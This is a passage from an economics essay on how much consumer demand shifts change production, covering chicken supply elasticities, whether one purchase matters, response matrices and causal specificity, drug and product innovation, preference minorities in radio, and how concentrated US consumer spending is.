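Norwood and Lusk estimate 0.76 for chicken, more than twice the 0.34 that the Department of Agriculture's elasticities give for poultry. For pork, their estimate is 0.74, compared with 0.61 from the department's elasticities, 0.52 from the teaching notes and 0.07 from Lusk and Tonsor's figure for hogs. The estimates may differ so much partly because they are based on different amounts of time for producers to respond.

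### Is the long-run response one for one?

*How much does consumption affect production?*, a forum essay, argues that these estimates describe the short run, and that k is close to 1 once producers have had time to adjust, because farms can produce more or less chicken at about the same cost per bird. If half of all chicken eaters became vegetarians, the price would drop at first and other people would eat more chicken. But if farmers could make a living at the lower price, they would already have been producing more, so they would cut back until the price recovered. The industry would end up about half its former size.

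Norwood and Lusk's own explanation of their figures supports the criticism that the figures are short-run. They attribute the limited response of beef and milk production partly to the time it takes to breed and raise cattle. That would explain why ranchers respond slowly, but not why their eventual response would be small.

McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, also expect production to respond nearly one for one in the long run. For chicken, they think the long run takes only six months to a year, because companies can cancel growers' contracts within that time and the land and labor have other uses. They acknowledge that no accurate studies of individual industries exist, because long-run supply is difficult to measure.

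But costs can depend on the size of the industry. Some places are better than others for raising chickens, and if the industry shrinks, the farms with the highest costs close first. The remaining farms can sell for less, so the price stays below its old level and part of the increase in other people's consumption becomes permanent. Economists call an industry whose costs rise as it grows an increasing-cost industry, and one whose costs stay the same a constant-cost industry.

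The disagreement comes down to one number. Let c be the percentage by which the cost per unit rises when the industry grows by 1 percent. In the long run competition keeps the price equal to cost, so if output changes by q percent, the price changes by c × q percent. Buyers' response to a demand shift D is then:

q = D − e_d × c × q

q = D / (1 + c × e_d)

This makes k equal to 1 / (1 + c × e_d). If c is zero, k is 1. If c is positive, k is below 1, but closer to 1 when buyers are less sensitive to price. If c is negative because larger farms or more research make chicken cheaper, k is above 1, which is impossible along an ordinary rising supply curve. The forum essay mentions both kinds of effect and uses k = 1 because it does not establish which is larger.

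There is some evidence that c is positive for meat. In *Some Economic Benefits and Costs of Vegetarianism*, Lusk and Norwood (2009) found that a sizable shift away from meat would significantly lower the price and production of corn. Because corn is used as feed, cheaper corn would lower the cost of raising the animals that people still want to eat.

McMullen and Halteman argue that when demand falls, the producers who leave are those with the weakest position or the best alternatives, which means that producers differ. They also argue that a fall in demand can't lower the price for long. Both claims can be true only if the differences between producers are small.

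Even so, c would have to be rather large to bring the long-run k for chicken down to 0.76. With the department's demand elasticity of 0.43, the cost of chicken would have to fall by about 0.7 percent for every 1 percent that the industry shrank. Cheaper feed and the closing of the worst farms might lower costs by half that much, which would make k about 0.86. The long-run figure is probably between 0.76 and 1, but nobody seems to have measured it, so this range is a judgment about costs.

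### Does one buyer make any difference?

Norwood and Lusk describe their figures as the effect of one person giving up one pound. Barrett and Raskoff point out that the analysis supports only the narrower claim that if some large number of people each buy one fewer chicken, production falls by 0.76 times that number. Norwood confirmed this to the philosopher Bob Fischer. Whether a single purchase has any effect is a separate question, which philosophers have argued about at length because it bears on whether a person who objects to factory farming has a reason to stop eating meat.

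Philosophers use the term "causal inefficacy objection" for the argument that one purchase makes no difference to production. American farms send about 9 billion chickens a year to slaughter, and no farmer hatches one fewer chick because one person orders tofu instead of chicken. Shops order in bulk from distributors, who order in bulk from processors.

The usual answer is a calculation. Suppose that a shop orders chickens in batches of 50, so that every fiftieth sale triggers a new order. A customer has a 1 in 50 chance of making the sale that triggers it, and if she does, the shop orders 50 more chickens. Her expected effect, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the effect, is:

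1/50 × 50 = 1 chicken

Batch size does not change the expected effect of a customer's choice, because larger batches make a change in production less likely but proportionally larger. Adding layers to the supply chain has the same result. McMullen and Halteman estimate the real threshold from the average large grower, who raises 329,000 chickens a year, or about 900 a day. If the smallest adjustment a distributor can make is to delay one grower's next flock by a day, a customer has about a 1 in 900 chance of changing production by 900 birds. In the short run, the expected effect also has to be multiplied by k, because a lower price leads other people to buy.

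Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, showed that the calculation can fail. His example is Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows this also knows that her chance of triggering the extra 5,000 shirts is far below 1 in 5,000, so her expected effect on production is close to zero.

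Budolfson thinks meat is similar. Some of it always passes its sell-by date and goes to pet food, and there is slack like this at every stage between the shop and the farm. He argues that even small buffers, if reliable, absorb one person's purchase almost every time. He also doubts that a tiny change in price would affect farmers much. He writes that ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow and accept whatever price the animals fetch.

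McMullen and Halteman reply that shoppers can know a buffer exists without knowing how close they are to the threshold. Unlike Richard's customers, they almost never know the seller's sales figures. If a warehouse reorders only when it is nearly empty, the buffer is simply a large batch, and the original calculation applies. A shop that always throws away a certain amount will do so whatever one customer does. Most ranchers may indeed ignore a small fall in price, but a few are always close to giving up, and the industry shrinks when they leave.

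They also note that a chicken left unsold today is still in stock when the shop places its next order. A purchase that triggers nothing now still brings the next threshold closer, unlike a vote, which has no effect on the next election. Budolfson's example excludes this because Richard's paper shirts disintegrate after a month. Fresh meat doesn't last long either, so the argument depends on shops recording sales as well as on unsold chickens staying in stock. Modern checkouts record sales, and many reorder automatically.

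Barrett and Raskoff defend the objection with the example of a shop that orders 10,000 chickens a month and usually sells about 9,750. It will cut its order by 500 only if sales fall below 9,500. Suppose sales stay between 9,600 and 9,900 unless something unusual happens. There is a 1 percent chance of that in any month, and it makes every level of sales equally likely. A customer then has a 1 in 50,000 chance of reducing the order by 500, so her expected effect is a hundredth of a chicken. This is true even if she does not know the shop's figures, as long as shops forecast their sales fairly well and change their plans only when a forecast proves badly wrong.

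Barrett and Raskoff think real shops have good reasons to behave this way, since an empty meat case drives customers away. By a low estimate, American grocery stores throw out 4.5 percent of their fresh meat. Barrett and Raskoff don't claim to know how small one person's effect is. They quote Norwood's view that "for all practical purposes, expected effects are impossible to determine", and they argue for veganism on the grounds that leaving the effort to others is unfair.

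Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, infer the effect of one purchase from the effect of many. Suppose that shoppers across the United States buy a million extra chickens in a week, and farms raise 760,000 more as a result. Each purchase then adds 0.76 of a chicken on average, so if some add almost nothing, others must add more than that. But a million purchases come to fewer than three per supermarket, and it would be odd if the second or third extra chicken bought at a supermarket affected production far more than the first.

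Isaacs and colleagues' second argument starts from uncertainty about national consumption. Suppose the best guess for the year is 9.6 billion chickens, with a 95 percent chance that the total is within 20 million of that. The thresholds may be far apart, but nobody knows where the total will fall among them, so the chance of being near one is spread fairly evenly. As an illustration, they calculate that if a million purchases add 760,000 chickens, then under these assumptions one purchase adds at least 0.68 of a chicken in expectation.

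They also count against the idea that a signal fades as it passes along the supply chain. If only one in ten of shops' orders reached suppliers, the expected effect of one purchase would fall to a tenth, and so would the expected effect of a million purchases. If large groups do affect production, most of the signal must be reaching producers.

The argument depends on the response to the million. As evidence, Isaacs and colleagues point out that chicken production and consumption have risen together for decades. This is weak evidence, because both would rise together whether tastes changed or chicken got cheaper. Their better example is the pandemic, when restaurant sales collapsed and, as the *New York Times* reported, a single processor was smashing 750,000 unhatched eggs a week. But that was a very large shock, and Barrett and Raskoff's shop would respond to a shock like that too.

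If every shop were like theirs, even a half-percent fall in the whole country's demand would reduce each supermarket's sales by fewer than three chickens a week, and almost no shop would change its order. Small changes in consumers' taste would then hardly affect production, though large ones could, so a value of k estimated from large changes would be badly misleading for small ones.

Real supply chains probably do not work this way. Shops differ in size, in what they order and in how close they are to a threshold, so a small change in national demand pushes some of them over. Distributors see the combined sales of many shops, in which random variation partly cancels out, and because margins on meat are thin, they lose money if they ignore a lasting fall of even half a percent. One buyer's expected effect is therefore likely to be of the same order as the average, although most purchases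 have no effect. An employee who knows her shop's ordering rule and its sales this month might correctly conclude that buying a chicken there makes no difference, but this cannot be true of every customer if a million of them together change what farms produce.

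## How preferences change the mix of goods, and which goods exist

When people come to prefer rye to white bread, demand for white bread falls and demand for rye rises. The formula for k treats each bread separately. But when the price of rye rises, some customers switch to white bread, which raises its price and leads a few of them to switch back.

### Many markets at once

To follow these effects, economists write the same two equations for every good, one for buyers and one for producers, and solve them all together. LibreTexts' *Finding Solutions in Equilibrium Models with Multiple Markets* says this becomes "a bit messy unless you use matrix algebra", which has its own rules for calculating with tables of numbers, called matrices.

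The demand matrix, E_D, has a row and a column for each good. The number in row i and column j is the percentage change in purchases of good i when the price of good j rises 1 percent. Where i and j are the same good, this is the ordinary price elasticity with its minus sign. The other numbers are cross-price elasticities, which are positive for substitutes, such as white and rye bread, and negative for goods that people use together, such as bread and butter. The supply matrix, E_S, gives producers' responses in the same way.

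D, p and q are now lists, with one demand shift, one price change and one output change for each good:

q = D + E_D × p

q = E_S × p

The same steps as for a single good then give:

p = (E_S − E_D)^-1 × D

q = E_S × (E_S − E_D)^-1 × D

The exponent −1 denotes the inverse of a matrix, the matrix counterpart of division. The matrix that multiplies D in the last line is the response matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the percentage change in the output of good i when people would buy 1 percent more of good j at the old prices. With only one good, the matrix is the single number k.

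Suppose a second town eats equal amounts of white and rye bread. When the price of either bread rises 1 percent, people buy 1 percent less of it and 0.4 percent more of the other, and bakers bake 1 percent more of it. E_S − E_D then has 2 in the two places on its diagonal and −0.4 in the other two. To invert it, swap the two diagonal numbers, change the signs of the others, and divide all four by 2 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 3.84. Multiplying by E_S changes nothing here, because both supply elasticities are 1 and bakers' output of each bread depends only on its own price. The response matrix is:

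| | People would buy 1% more rye | People would buy 1% more white |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rye output | +0.52% | +0.10% |
| Change in white output | +0.10% | +0.52% |

If people would buy 10 percent more rye at current prices and their taste for white bread stays the same, bakers make 5.2 percent more rye and 1.0 percent more white. White bread output rises because rye now costs 5.2 percent more and some people switch. The single-market formula would have given 5.0 percent for rye. The true figure is slightly higher because the price of white bread rises too, so rye eaters have less reason to switch.

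If people would buy 10 percent more rye and 10 percent less white, output of rye rises 4.2 percent and output of white falls 4.2 percent. If they would buy 10 percent less of both, perhaps because low-carbohydrate diets become fashionable, output of each falls 6.25 percent.

The same 10 percent shift in demand changes output more in the last case because both breads get cheaper together, so nobody gains by switching from one to the other. A 1 percent fall in both prices raises purchases of each by only 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 percent, so the share of the shift that reaches output is 1 / (1 + 0.6), or 0.625. When rye gets more expensive and white gets cheaper, buyers have two reasons to prefer white. If each price moves by 1 percent, purchases of rye fall by 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 percent, and the share is 1 / (1 + 1.4), or 0.42.

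This matters for estimates of what happens when someone gives up meat. If a person gives up chicken, its price falls slightly, and some people respond by eating more chicken and less pork. Separate estimates of k for chicken and pork leave out that fall in pork consumption, so adding them up understates the effect of giving up both.

Bakers may also use the same ovens for both breads. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in the price of rye still leads them to bake 1 percent more rye, but also 0.5 percent less white, and that the same holds with the two breads swapped.

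| Change in what people would buy at the old prices | Output with separate ovens | Output with shared ovens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more rye | rye +5.2%, white +1.0% | rye +4.9%, white −0.3% |
| 10% more rye and 10% less white | rye +4.2%, white −4.2% | rye +5.2%, white −5.2% |
| 10% less of both | −6.25% each | −4.5% each |

When breads share ovens, the mix of breads responds more to taste and the total responds less. In an economy where workers and machines can easily move between products, the mix of goods might therefore follow changes in taste quite closely, even if total output hardly responds when people want more or less of everything.

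Like k, the response matrix is exact only for small changes, and it needs far more data than k does. A thousand products have a million demand elasticities, so economists have to group products or assume a pattern in how people substitute between them. Mistakes in the cross elasticities then affect the whole matrix.

### Strong influence and specific influence

The size of the numbers in the response matrix measures causal strength, or how much production changes when preferences change. Whether different preferences lead to different production is a separate property, which philosophers call causal specificity. Most of their work on it concerns genes.

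Ferreira Ruiz (2021), in *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for*, describes how C. Kenneth Waters used causal specificity to explain why biologists single out DNA among the many things a cell needs to make RNA, the molecule that carries copies of genetic instructions. Different changes to the DNA sequence produce many different RNA molecules. The enzyme that does the copying is just as necessary, but changing it mostly slows or stops the process.

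Bread production has many causes. A power cut would stop a town's bakeries, but no change in the electricity supply would make them bake rye instead of white bread. Anyone who says that consumers direct production presumably means that their preferences influence which goods are made, much as DNA influences which proteins a cell makes. *Causal selection in context* (2025) discusses accounts on which properties such as specificity give scientists an objective reason to emphasize some causes over others, even though their choice also depends on what they want to explain.

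James Woodward, a philosopher who studies causation, compares a radio's tuning dial with its on/off switch. Both affect what comes out of the speaker, but only the dial controls which station plays. He calls a cause specific if it has many possible states, each state leads to one state of the effect, few states lead to the same effect, and its states together can produce most of the possible effects. A cause is more specific the closer it comes to the ideal of a one-to-one match between its states and those of the effect.

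For example, suppose that 100 more families want to live in a town, and its only developer responds by building 75 more homes. Whether the families want bungalows, townhouses, apartments or farmhouses, the developer builds the same three-bedroom house, and they buy it because they need somewhere to live. Demand strongly affects how many homes are built, with k at 0.75, but not which kind. In a response matrix whose entries count homes rather than percentages, the columns for the four kinds of home would be identical. If 100 families switched from wanting bungalows to wanting apartments, the effects would cancel and the developer would change nothing.

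Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned the idea into a number using information theory. They start from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the entropy in bits is:

H = −(p1 × log2 p1 + p2 × log2 p2 + ...)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely outcomes has 2. Specificity is the amount by which setting the cause from outside reduces uncertainty about the effect:

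specificity = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

Here E is the effect and Ĉ is the cause, and the hat means that an intervention has set its value. H(E | Ĉ) is the uncertainty about E that remains once we know that value.

Suppose the newcomers are equally likely to want any of the four kinds of home. If the developer always builds what they want, H(E) is 2 bits and knowing their taste tells us exactly what he will build, so specificity is 2 bits. If he has one design for people who want bungalows or farmhouses and another for everyone else, specificity is 1 bit. If he always builds the standard house, H(E) and specificity are both zero.

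The last figure changes if we include the possibility that no newcomers arrive. The developer then builds extra houses in four of five equally likely cases and none in the fifth, so specificity is 0.72 bits out of a possible 2.32. Demand works like the radio's switch here, since it controls whether the developer builds but not what the developer builds.

Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity has no definite value until we say how likely each state of the cause is. If 97 percent of newcomer groups wanted bungalows and 1 percent wanted each of the other kinds, a developer who always built the right home would score only 0.24 bits. He would be as responsive as before, but the groups' wants would vary less. Equal probabilities seem better for judging what a market could do if tastes changed, while actual probabilities describe how much varied influence people are having now.

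Specificity measures neither how strongly production responds to preferences nor whether people get what they want. The developer who matches every taste scores 2 bits whether he builds 75 homes for every 100 families or only one. He would also score 2 bits if he built apartments whenever people wanted bungalows and bungalows whenever they wanted apartments. For consumers to direct production in any useful sense, output also has to move toward what they asked for. The diagonal of the response matrix measures this, since it gives the change in each good's output when demand for that good rises.

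Ferreira Ruiz argues that specificity combines two independent things, which she calls connectedness and repertoire. Roughly, connectedness is how reliably each state of the cause leads to its own effect, and repertoire is how many different states there are. Different combinations of the two can give the same score. A baker who sells two breads and always bakes the one people want scores 1 bit. A baker with eight breads in two groups of four also scores 1 bit if he can tell only which group contains the bread people want and picks one from that group at random. The first baker could serve people better by adding breads, while the second needs to find out more exactly which bread they want.

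An effect can have more than one specific cause. Ferreira Ruiz reports that, by the 2015 measure, the factors that cut and rejoin RNA are comparable to DNA in specificity. Likewise, a developer's own fondness for bungalows could influence what he builds as specifically as his customers' tastes do.

Goods can also be so similar that the mix barely responds. If the second town's breads had own-price elasticities of −5 and cross elasticities of 4.5, a 10 percent fall in demand for both would cut output by 6.7 percent, but a 10 percent shift from white to rye would change the output of each by less than 1 percent. This would matter little to the buyers, and is less worrying than a weak response to a strong preference, because a shift of that size would mean they valued rye only about 1 percent more than before and white about 1 percent less.

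### Goods that nobody sells yet

The response matrix covers only goods that are already on sale. A good that nobody makes has no price, and a percentage change from zero output is undefined. Sales records also don't show the people who would love to buy it.

A firm has to pay for research, design and machinery before it can sell a new product. Launching the product is profitable only if expected sales, multiplied by the profit on each unit, cover these fixed costs, which stay the same however many units the firm sells. Market size therefore matters for a launch in a way that it doesn't for baking one more loaf of rye. Economists ask by what percentage the number of new products rises when the market grows 1 percent, rather than how output responds to price.

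A good new drug creates sales, so large markets would tend to have more new drugs even if firms ignored market size when choosing what to develop. Economists therefore need an instrument, as they did for fish, and they usually use demographics.

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the aging of the American baby boom to study how market size affects the development of new drugs. They held fixed how the use of each drug category varied with age, and calculated how much each category's potential market grew or shrank as the population aged and incomes changed. They then compared these changes with the new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration approved. As the boomers grew older, fewer new drugs arrived in categories used mostly by the young, and more arrived in those used by the middle-aged.

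The theory behind their study is simple. Firms do research on a type of drug as long as the expected profit covers the cost, and each new drug replaces the best existing one. If Y is the total income of the people who need the drug, and r is the interest rate, the rate at which new drugs arrive is:

n = a × Y − r

The number a is larger when research is more productive, when people spend more of their income on the drug, and when the profit margin is higher. If a × Y is below r, nobody researches the drug. When a × Y is well above r, the number of new drugs grows roughly in proportion to the market.

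Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1 percent larger potential market increased the number of new nongeneric drugs by about 4 percent. The increase was 4 to 6 percent for the 442 drugs whose active ingredient was new to the United States. The number of these drugs responded to both the current market and the market five years ahead. Since drugs take 10 to 15 years to go from research to approval, firms seem to have anticipated changes in demand 10 to 20 years in advance.

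Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, found a much smaller response of 0.23 percent. They studied sales data from 14 countries, including China, Brazil and the United States, from 1997 to 2007. To isolate changes in demand not caused by new drugs, they used population, national income and the number of deaths from the diseases that each class of drug treats. They counted only new chemical entities, not new forms of existing drugs.

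The 0.23 figure is an average of separate estimates for different classes of drugs. In a 2014 draft, Dubois and colleagues also reported an estimate of 0.10 when they assumed that all classes respond equally, and their methods gave results from 0.03 to 0.32. They calculate that it takes about $2.5 billion of extra revenue over a drug's lifetime to bring one more new drug to market. This fits what companies spend. Developing a drug cost $800 million to $1 billion, and production and marketing take perhaps half of revenue, so a drug would need to earn $1.6 to $2 billion to break even.

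The fair comparison is between an elasticity of about 1 from Acemoglu and Linn and 0.23 from Dubois and colleagues. Dubois and colleagues instead compare 4 with 0.23, and object that an elasticity of 4 would mean that each further drug gets cheaper to invent, which is hard to believe of the pharmaceutical industry. But the 4 is the response to the potential market, which Acemoglu and Linn predicted from age and income. They report that a 1 percent rise in the potential market went with a rise of about 4 percent in actual sales, so the number of new drugs rose by roughly 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in actual sales.

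That gap is still large. If the market for heart drugs doubled, an elasticity of 1 would double the number of new ones, while 0.23 would add only about 17 percent. The smaller figure may be more accurate. Some of the growth in actual sales in Acemoglu and Linn's data could have come from the new drugs themselves, which would make the conversion from potential to actual sales unreliable. Dubois and colleagues also had data on sales in other countries, which matter to any company deciding what to develop.

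There are good reasons to expect a less than proportional response. More drugs for the same disease compete with each other, which lowers their prices. More research teams are likely to duplicate each other's work, and the easy discoveries run out. Dubois and colleagues illustrate the effect of competition with a model in which drugs are evenly spaced around a circle of possible needs and each patient prefers the closest one. If the number of drugs doubles, each has half as many patients and has to charge half as much, because the nearest alternative is twice as close. Each drug then earns a quarter as much, so it takes four times as many patients to support twice as many drugs. The elasticity of the number of drugs with respect to the number of patients is therefore 0.5.

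In this model, industry revenue only doubles when the number of patients quadruples, so the elasticity with respect to revenue is still 1. Price competition therefore cannot explain the estimate of 0.23, which measures the response to revenue. Dubois and colleagues infer that the fixed cost of each new drug must rise as the market grows, though they cannot tell whether this is because firms pay for better drugs or because drugs of the same quality get harder to find.

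Other researchers measured different outcomes and got different estimates. According to Dubois and colleagues, Frank Lichtenberg found that 1 percent more cancer patients led to 0.58 percent more chemotherapy regimens. Margaret Blume-Kohout and Neeraj Sood studied Medicare Part D, which extended drug insurance to many older Americans, and found that a 1 percent larger market led to 2.8 percent more early clinical trials. The number of trials may respond more than the number of finished drugs because many of the extra trials fail.

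These elasticities are not values of k, because they measure changes in the number of new drugs rather than in how many pills people take. A new drug also counts the same whether it is a great advance or a slight variation on an old one. Most patients have insurance, so drug companies respond largely to demand from insurers and governments acting for them.

### More choice and lower prices in shops

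*The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (Jaravel 2018) applied a similar design to ordinary shopping. It used records from about 50,000 American households that scanned the barcodes of what they bought between 2004 and 2015, along with sales data from more than 100 retail chains. The data cover 1,042 narrow product categories, such as ricotta cheese and pet litter liners.

Groups that differ in age, education, race or region spend differently. Jaravel measured each group's spending pattern at the start of the period and held it fixed, so that predicted demand for a category changed only because some groups grew faster than others. Where demand grew faster, firms introduced more products, and the prices of existing products rose less. One extra percentage point of demand growth lowered inflation for existing products by 0.42 percentage points a year, or by 0.62 points when the benefit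 of greater variety is included.

Here prices fell as demand grew, whereas the town's rye bread became more expensive when more people wanted it. Jaravel attributes at least half of the fall to lower markups, as new products compete with old ones. He found that growing demand lowered prices, but demand that was merely high did not. In his example, sales of organic food grew 11.2 percent a year between 2004 and 2015, compared with 2.8 percent for all food, while the price premium for organic spinach fell from 60 percent to 7 percent.

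k is above 1 when more demand lowers the price, as it would in an industry whose costs fall as it grows. A study of how rye production responded over a few weeks could find a k of 0.75 and leave out the new bakeries that opened the next year.

Jaravel's finding is about fast-growing categories relative to others, so it does not conflict with the evidence that average markups on American consumer products rose over roughly the same years. Growth and rising inequality increased demand most for things that richer households buy, so those households gained more from the new products than poorer ones did.

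The studies of drugs and groceries provide only limited evidence about preferences, because in both, demand changed when there were more people of a certain kind, and nobody's tastes had to change. Firms may not care why they have more customers, but the cause of higher demand did matter for the monopolist discussed earlier, which expanded fully when it gained buyers with the same tastes and not at all when its existing buyers became more attached to the product. The cause might also matter for launching a new product, though in the other direction, because more attached buyers will pay more, which helps to cover fixed costs even if sales stay the same.

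### When a group is too small to matter

Joel Waldfogel studied what he calls preference minorities, groups whose tastes differ from those of most people around them. According to Knowledge at Wharton, markets fail to serve these groups when production involves large fixed costs and groups want different things. Waldfogel calls this effect "the tyranny of the market".

For example, suppose a radio station costs $1 million a year to run, and advertisers pay $50 a year for each regular listener. The station then needs 20,000 listeners to cover its costs. If 15,000 people in a city would listen to a station in their own language, nobody will start one, and nobody will if that number grows to 19,000. If it then grows by another 1,000, someone will start a station.

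A single purchase of chicken also usually changes nothing, but shops are at different distances from their next order, so some purchases trigger one and the average purchase has an effect. A group of 15,000 listeners stays 5,000 short of the number needed year after year, and everyone in the business knows it, so the expected effect of one more listener is practically zero.

The missing station might even be worth more than it costs. If each of the 15,000 valued it at $100 a year, they would get $1.5 million of benefit from a station that costs $1 million. But advertisers would pay only $750,000, so the station would lose money. Measuring k from existing stations would not capture any of this.

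In *Preference Externalities*, Waldfogel found that American radio listeners benefit greatly from having more neighbors who share their tastes, and little or not at all from having more neighbors who do not. Cities with larger black populations had more stations aimed at black listeners, and a larger share of black residents listened to the radio. A larger white population did not increase either, and may have reduced them, so small groups got less variety.

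*Who Benefits Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?* considers the same question for black and white readers of daily newspapers. A newspaper can also change its content to suit its readers, so when one group grows, the paper may become less appealing to the other. That group can then lose a product it liked even though its own tastes and numbers have not changed.

Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014) point out in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* that a minority can get less variety even when the market treats it fairly. A radio station for 15,000 people costs as much as one for 150,000, so even a planner who cared equally about everyone would give the larger group more stations. To test for bias, they estimated how much weight a planner would have to give each group's listeners to choose the stations that the market produced. The weights were two to three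 times as high for white listeners as for black listeners, and 1.5 to 2 times as high for non-Hispanic as for Hispanic listeners.

These weights are a better measure than a count of stations because they allow for fixed costs. But they rely on a model of why stations enter the market and how much listeners value them, and that model is harder to check than a count. Listening across groups is a further complication. Hispanic listeners tune in to stations aimed at others more than black listeners do, and white listeners tune in to stations aimed at black listeners more than non-Hispanics tune in to Spanish-language ones.

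Small groups are better served when they can pool their demand. Two cities with 15,000 interested listeners each cannot support two local stations, but a satellite station that reaches both would have 30,000. Waldfogel noted that satellite and internet services could help people whose tastes differ from their neighbors'. Marginal Revolution's *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), a review of his book, praises his account of fixed costs but finds him too pessimistic about markets and calls for more emphasis on satellite radio. It also gives an example where technology helps less. A theater in Topeka, Kansas, will not hire a cast to perform Samuel Beckett for five people, and they cannot easily pool their demand with theatergoers in New York.

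## Whose demand counts, and which needs it leaves out

A theater in Topeka can ignore five Beckett fans, but once a good is on sale, its output usually responds at least a little to demand from every group that buys it. The size of the response depends on how much the group buys.

Suppose students buy 30 percent of a city's pizza and k, the share of a demand shift that reaches production, is 0.5. If students come to want 10 percent less pizza at the current price, total demand falls by 3 percent and output falls by half of that:

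0.30 × 10% × 0.5 = 1.5%

For any group g that makes a share s_g of purchases and whose own demand shifts by D_g percent, the change in output is:

q = s_g × D_g × k

The same k applies to every group, because losing a sale affects a pizzeria the same way whoever stopped buying. A group with twice the share of purchases therefore has twice the influence.

The resulting price change can still affect groups very differently. Suppose the finding about fiber reaches only the richer half of the first town, who would now buy 200 more rye loaves a day at $4. Each half bought 500 loaves before, but a 10 percent rise in price makes the richer half give up 10 loaves and the poorer half 40. The town's elasticity of demand is still 0.5, so the price still rises to $4.40 and bakers still bake 150 more loaves. The richer half ends up with 690 loaves a day and the poorer half with 460, which is 40 fewer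 than before, although poorer people's tastes have not changed. The value of k is still 0.75 because it does not measure this transfer.

### Spending as voting

Fetter's remark that every penny gives a right of vote was widely repeated. Mid-twentieth-century economics textbooks taught the idea as "dollar voting", and the economist James Buchanan examined the comparison between spending and voting in *Individual Choice in Voting and the Market* (1954).

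In some ways buying gives people more say than voting does. If 60 percent of a town prefers white bread and 40 percent prefers rye, a vote on which bread to bake would give everyone white, while bakers who follow sales will make both. Minorities lose this advantage when fixed costs are high, as with the radio stations. Buyers can also show how strongly they want something by paying more, whereas a voter who cares intensely gets one vote, the same as a neighbor who barely cares.

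The amount someone would pay for a good depends on how much money they have as well as how much they want it. If one shopper would pay $8 for a loaf and another would pay $5, the first may be hungrier or just richer. A consumer's influence on production also varies from good to good. Someone who has never smoked can't reduce tobacco production by buying less, but can vote for a tobacco tax.

The most obvious difference, as Hutt knew, is that people have very unequal amounts to spend.

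### How concentrated is American spending?

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, estimates that the top fifth of American earners account for 47 to 65 percent of consumer spending, with a central estimate of 59 percent. Chen credits the forecasting firm Moody's Analytics and the news site Axios, and dates both references to 2023. Moody's also calculated 59 percent for the third quarter of 2025, according to a review of the competing measures by Horwich (2026), *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* Chen's central estimate is therefore probably a Moody's figure, though perhaps a newer one than the 2023 date implies. By June 2026 Moody's had raised its estimate to 60 percent, according to Pringle (2026), in *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*.

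If the top fifth of households does 59 percent of the spending, the other four fifths do 41 percent. Dividing each share by the number of households behind it gives the weight of a household in the top fifth compared with one outside it:

(59 / 20) / (41 / 80) = 5.8

Averaged over all goods, a 10 percent shift in a top-fifth household's demand then affects production as much as the same shift in 5.8 other households. The ratio per person is lower, because richer households are larger. In Texas, households in the highest income fifth average 3.2 people and those in the lowest average 1.8, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If household sizes were similar across the country, each person in the top fifth would have about 4.4 times the weight of each person outside it.

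Moody's estimates this spending indirectly. It combines the Federal Reserve's data on who owns which assets with data on how much money flows into those assets to estimate how much each income group saves. It then subtracts saving from disposable income and treats the rest as spending, so any error in income or saving carries over into the spending figure.

Antoine Levy, an economist at Berkeley, argues that Moody's results, which put the top tenth of Americans at 45.8 percent of spending in 2025, are implausible. He notes that most estimates give this group 30 to 37 percent of income after taxes and transfers (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). People with high incomes also save more, so their share of spending should be lower still. Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's, is more confident that the share has risen than about its level, and said he "wouldn't die on the hill" of the 45 percent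 figure.

A government survey of household spending produces a much lower figure. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026), households in the highest fifth spent an average of $159,512 in 2025. The average for the other households works out at about $62,500, so the top fifth accounted for 39 percent of the total.

This survey probably understates the top fifth's share, since the richest people are the most reluctant to discuss their finances. Hoham and Yang, in *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, found that the top fifth has about 47 percent of the income in the government's spending survey but 60 percent in a Federal Reserve survey that covers affluent households better. Using a tax-adjusted version of the Moody's method, they found that the top fifth did 57 percent of the spending between 2020 and mid-2025.

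| Estimate | Top fifth's share of spending | Weight of a household in the top fifth relative to one outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, 2025 | 39% | 2.6 |
| Hoham and Yang, 2020 to mid-2025 | 57% | 5.3 |
| Moody's, third quarter of 2025 | 59% | 5.8 |
| Moody's, reported in June 2026 | 60% | 6.0 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has tried to correct the survey in its *Distribution of Personal Consumption Expenditures*, which scales households' answers up to match total national consumption, adjusts for underreporting by the biggest spenders and adds what others spend on a household's behalf, such as an employer's payments for health insurance. Even so, the top tenth's share was only 25.7 percent in 2023, as Horwich notes, down from 26.3 percent in 2000.

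The estimates differ in trend as well as level. Hoham and Yang found a modest rise, from 53 percent in the 1990s to 57 percent. Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026) cites the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics, which found that the wealthiest households' share had stayed at about 40 percent for 25 years.

The top fifth's true share of spending is probably between 39 and 59 percent. The upper figure seems too high because these households receive about 60 percent of the income and pay higher tax rates, so they would have to save very little or draw heavily on their wealth to spend that much. This is possible, since some do borrow against their assets.

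Growth in spending may be more concentrated than spending itself. Moody's estimates that the top fifth's spending grew 4 percent after inflation in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while everyone else's did not grow. If so, firms looking for growing markets had reason to focus mainly on what richer households wanted, which is also where Jaravel found the most new products.

### Tracing production to its final buyers

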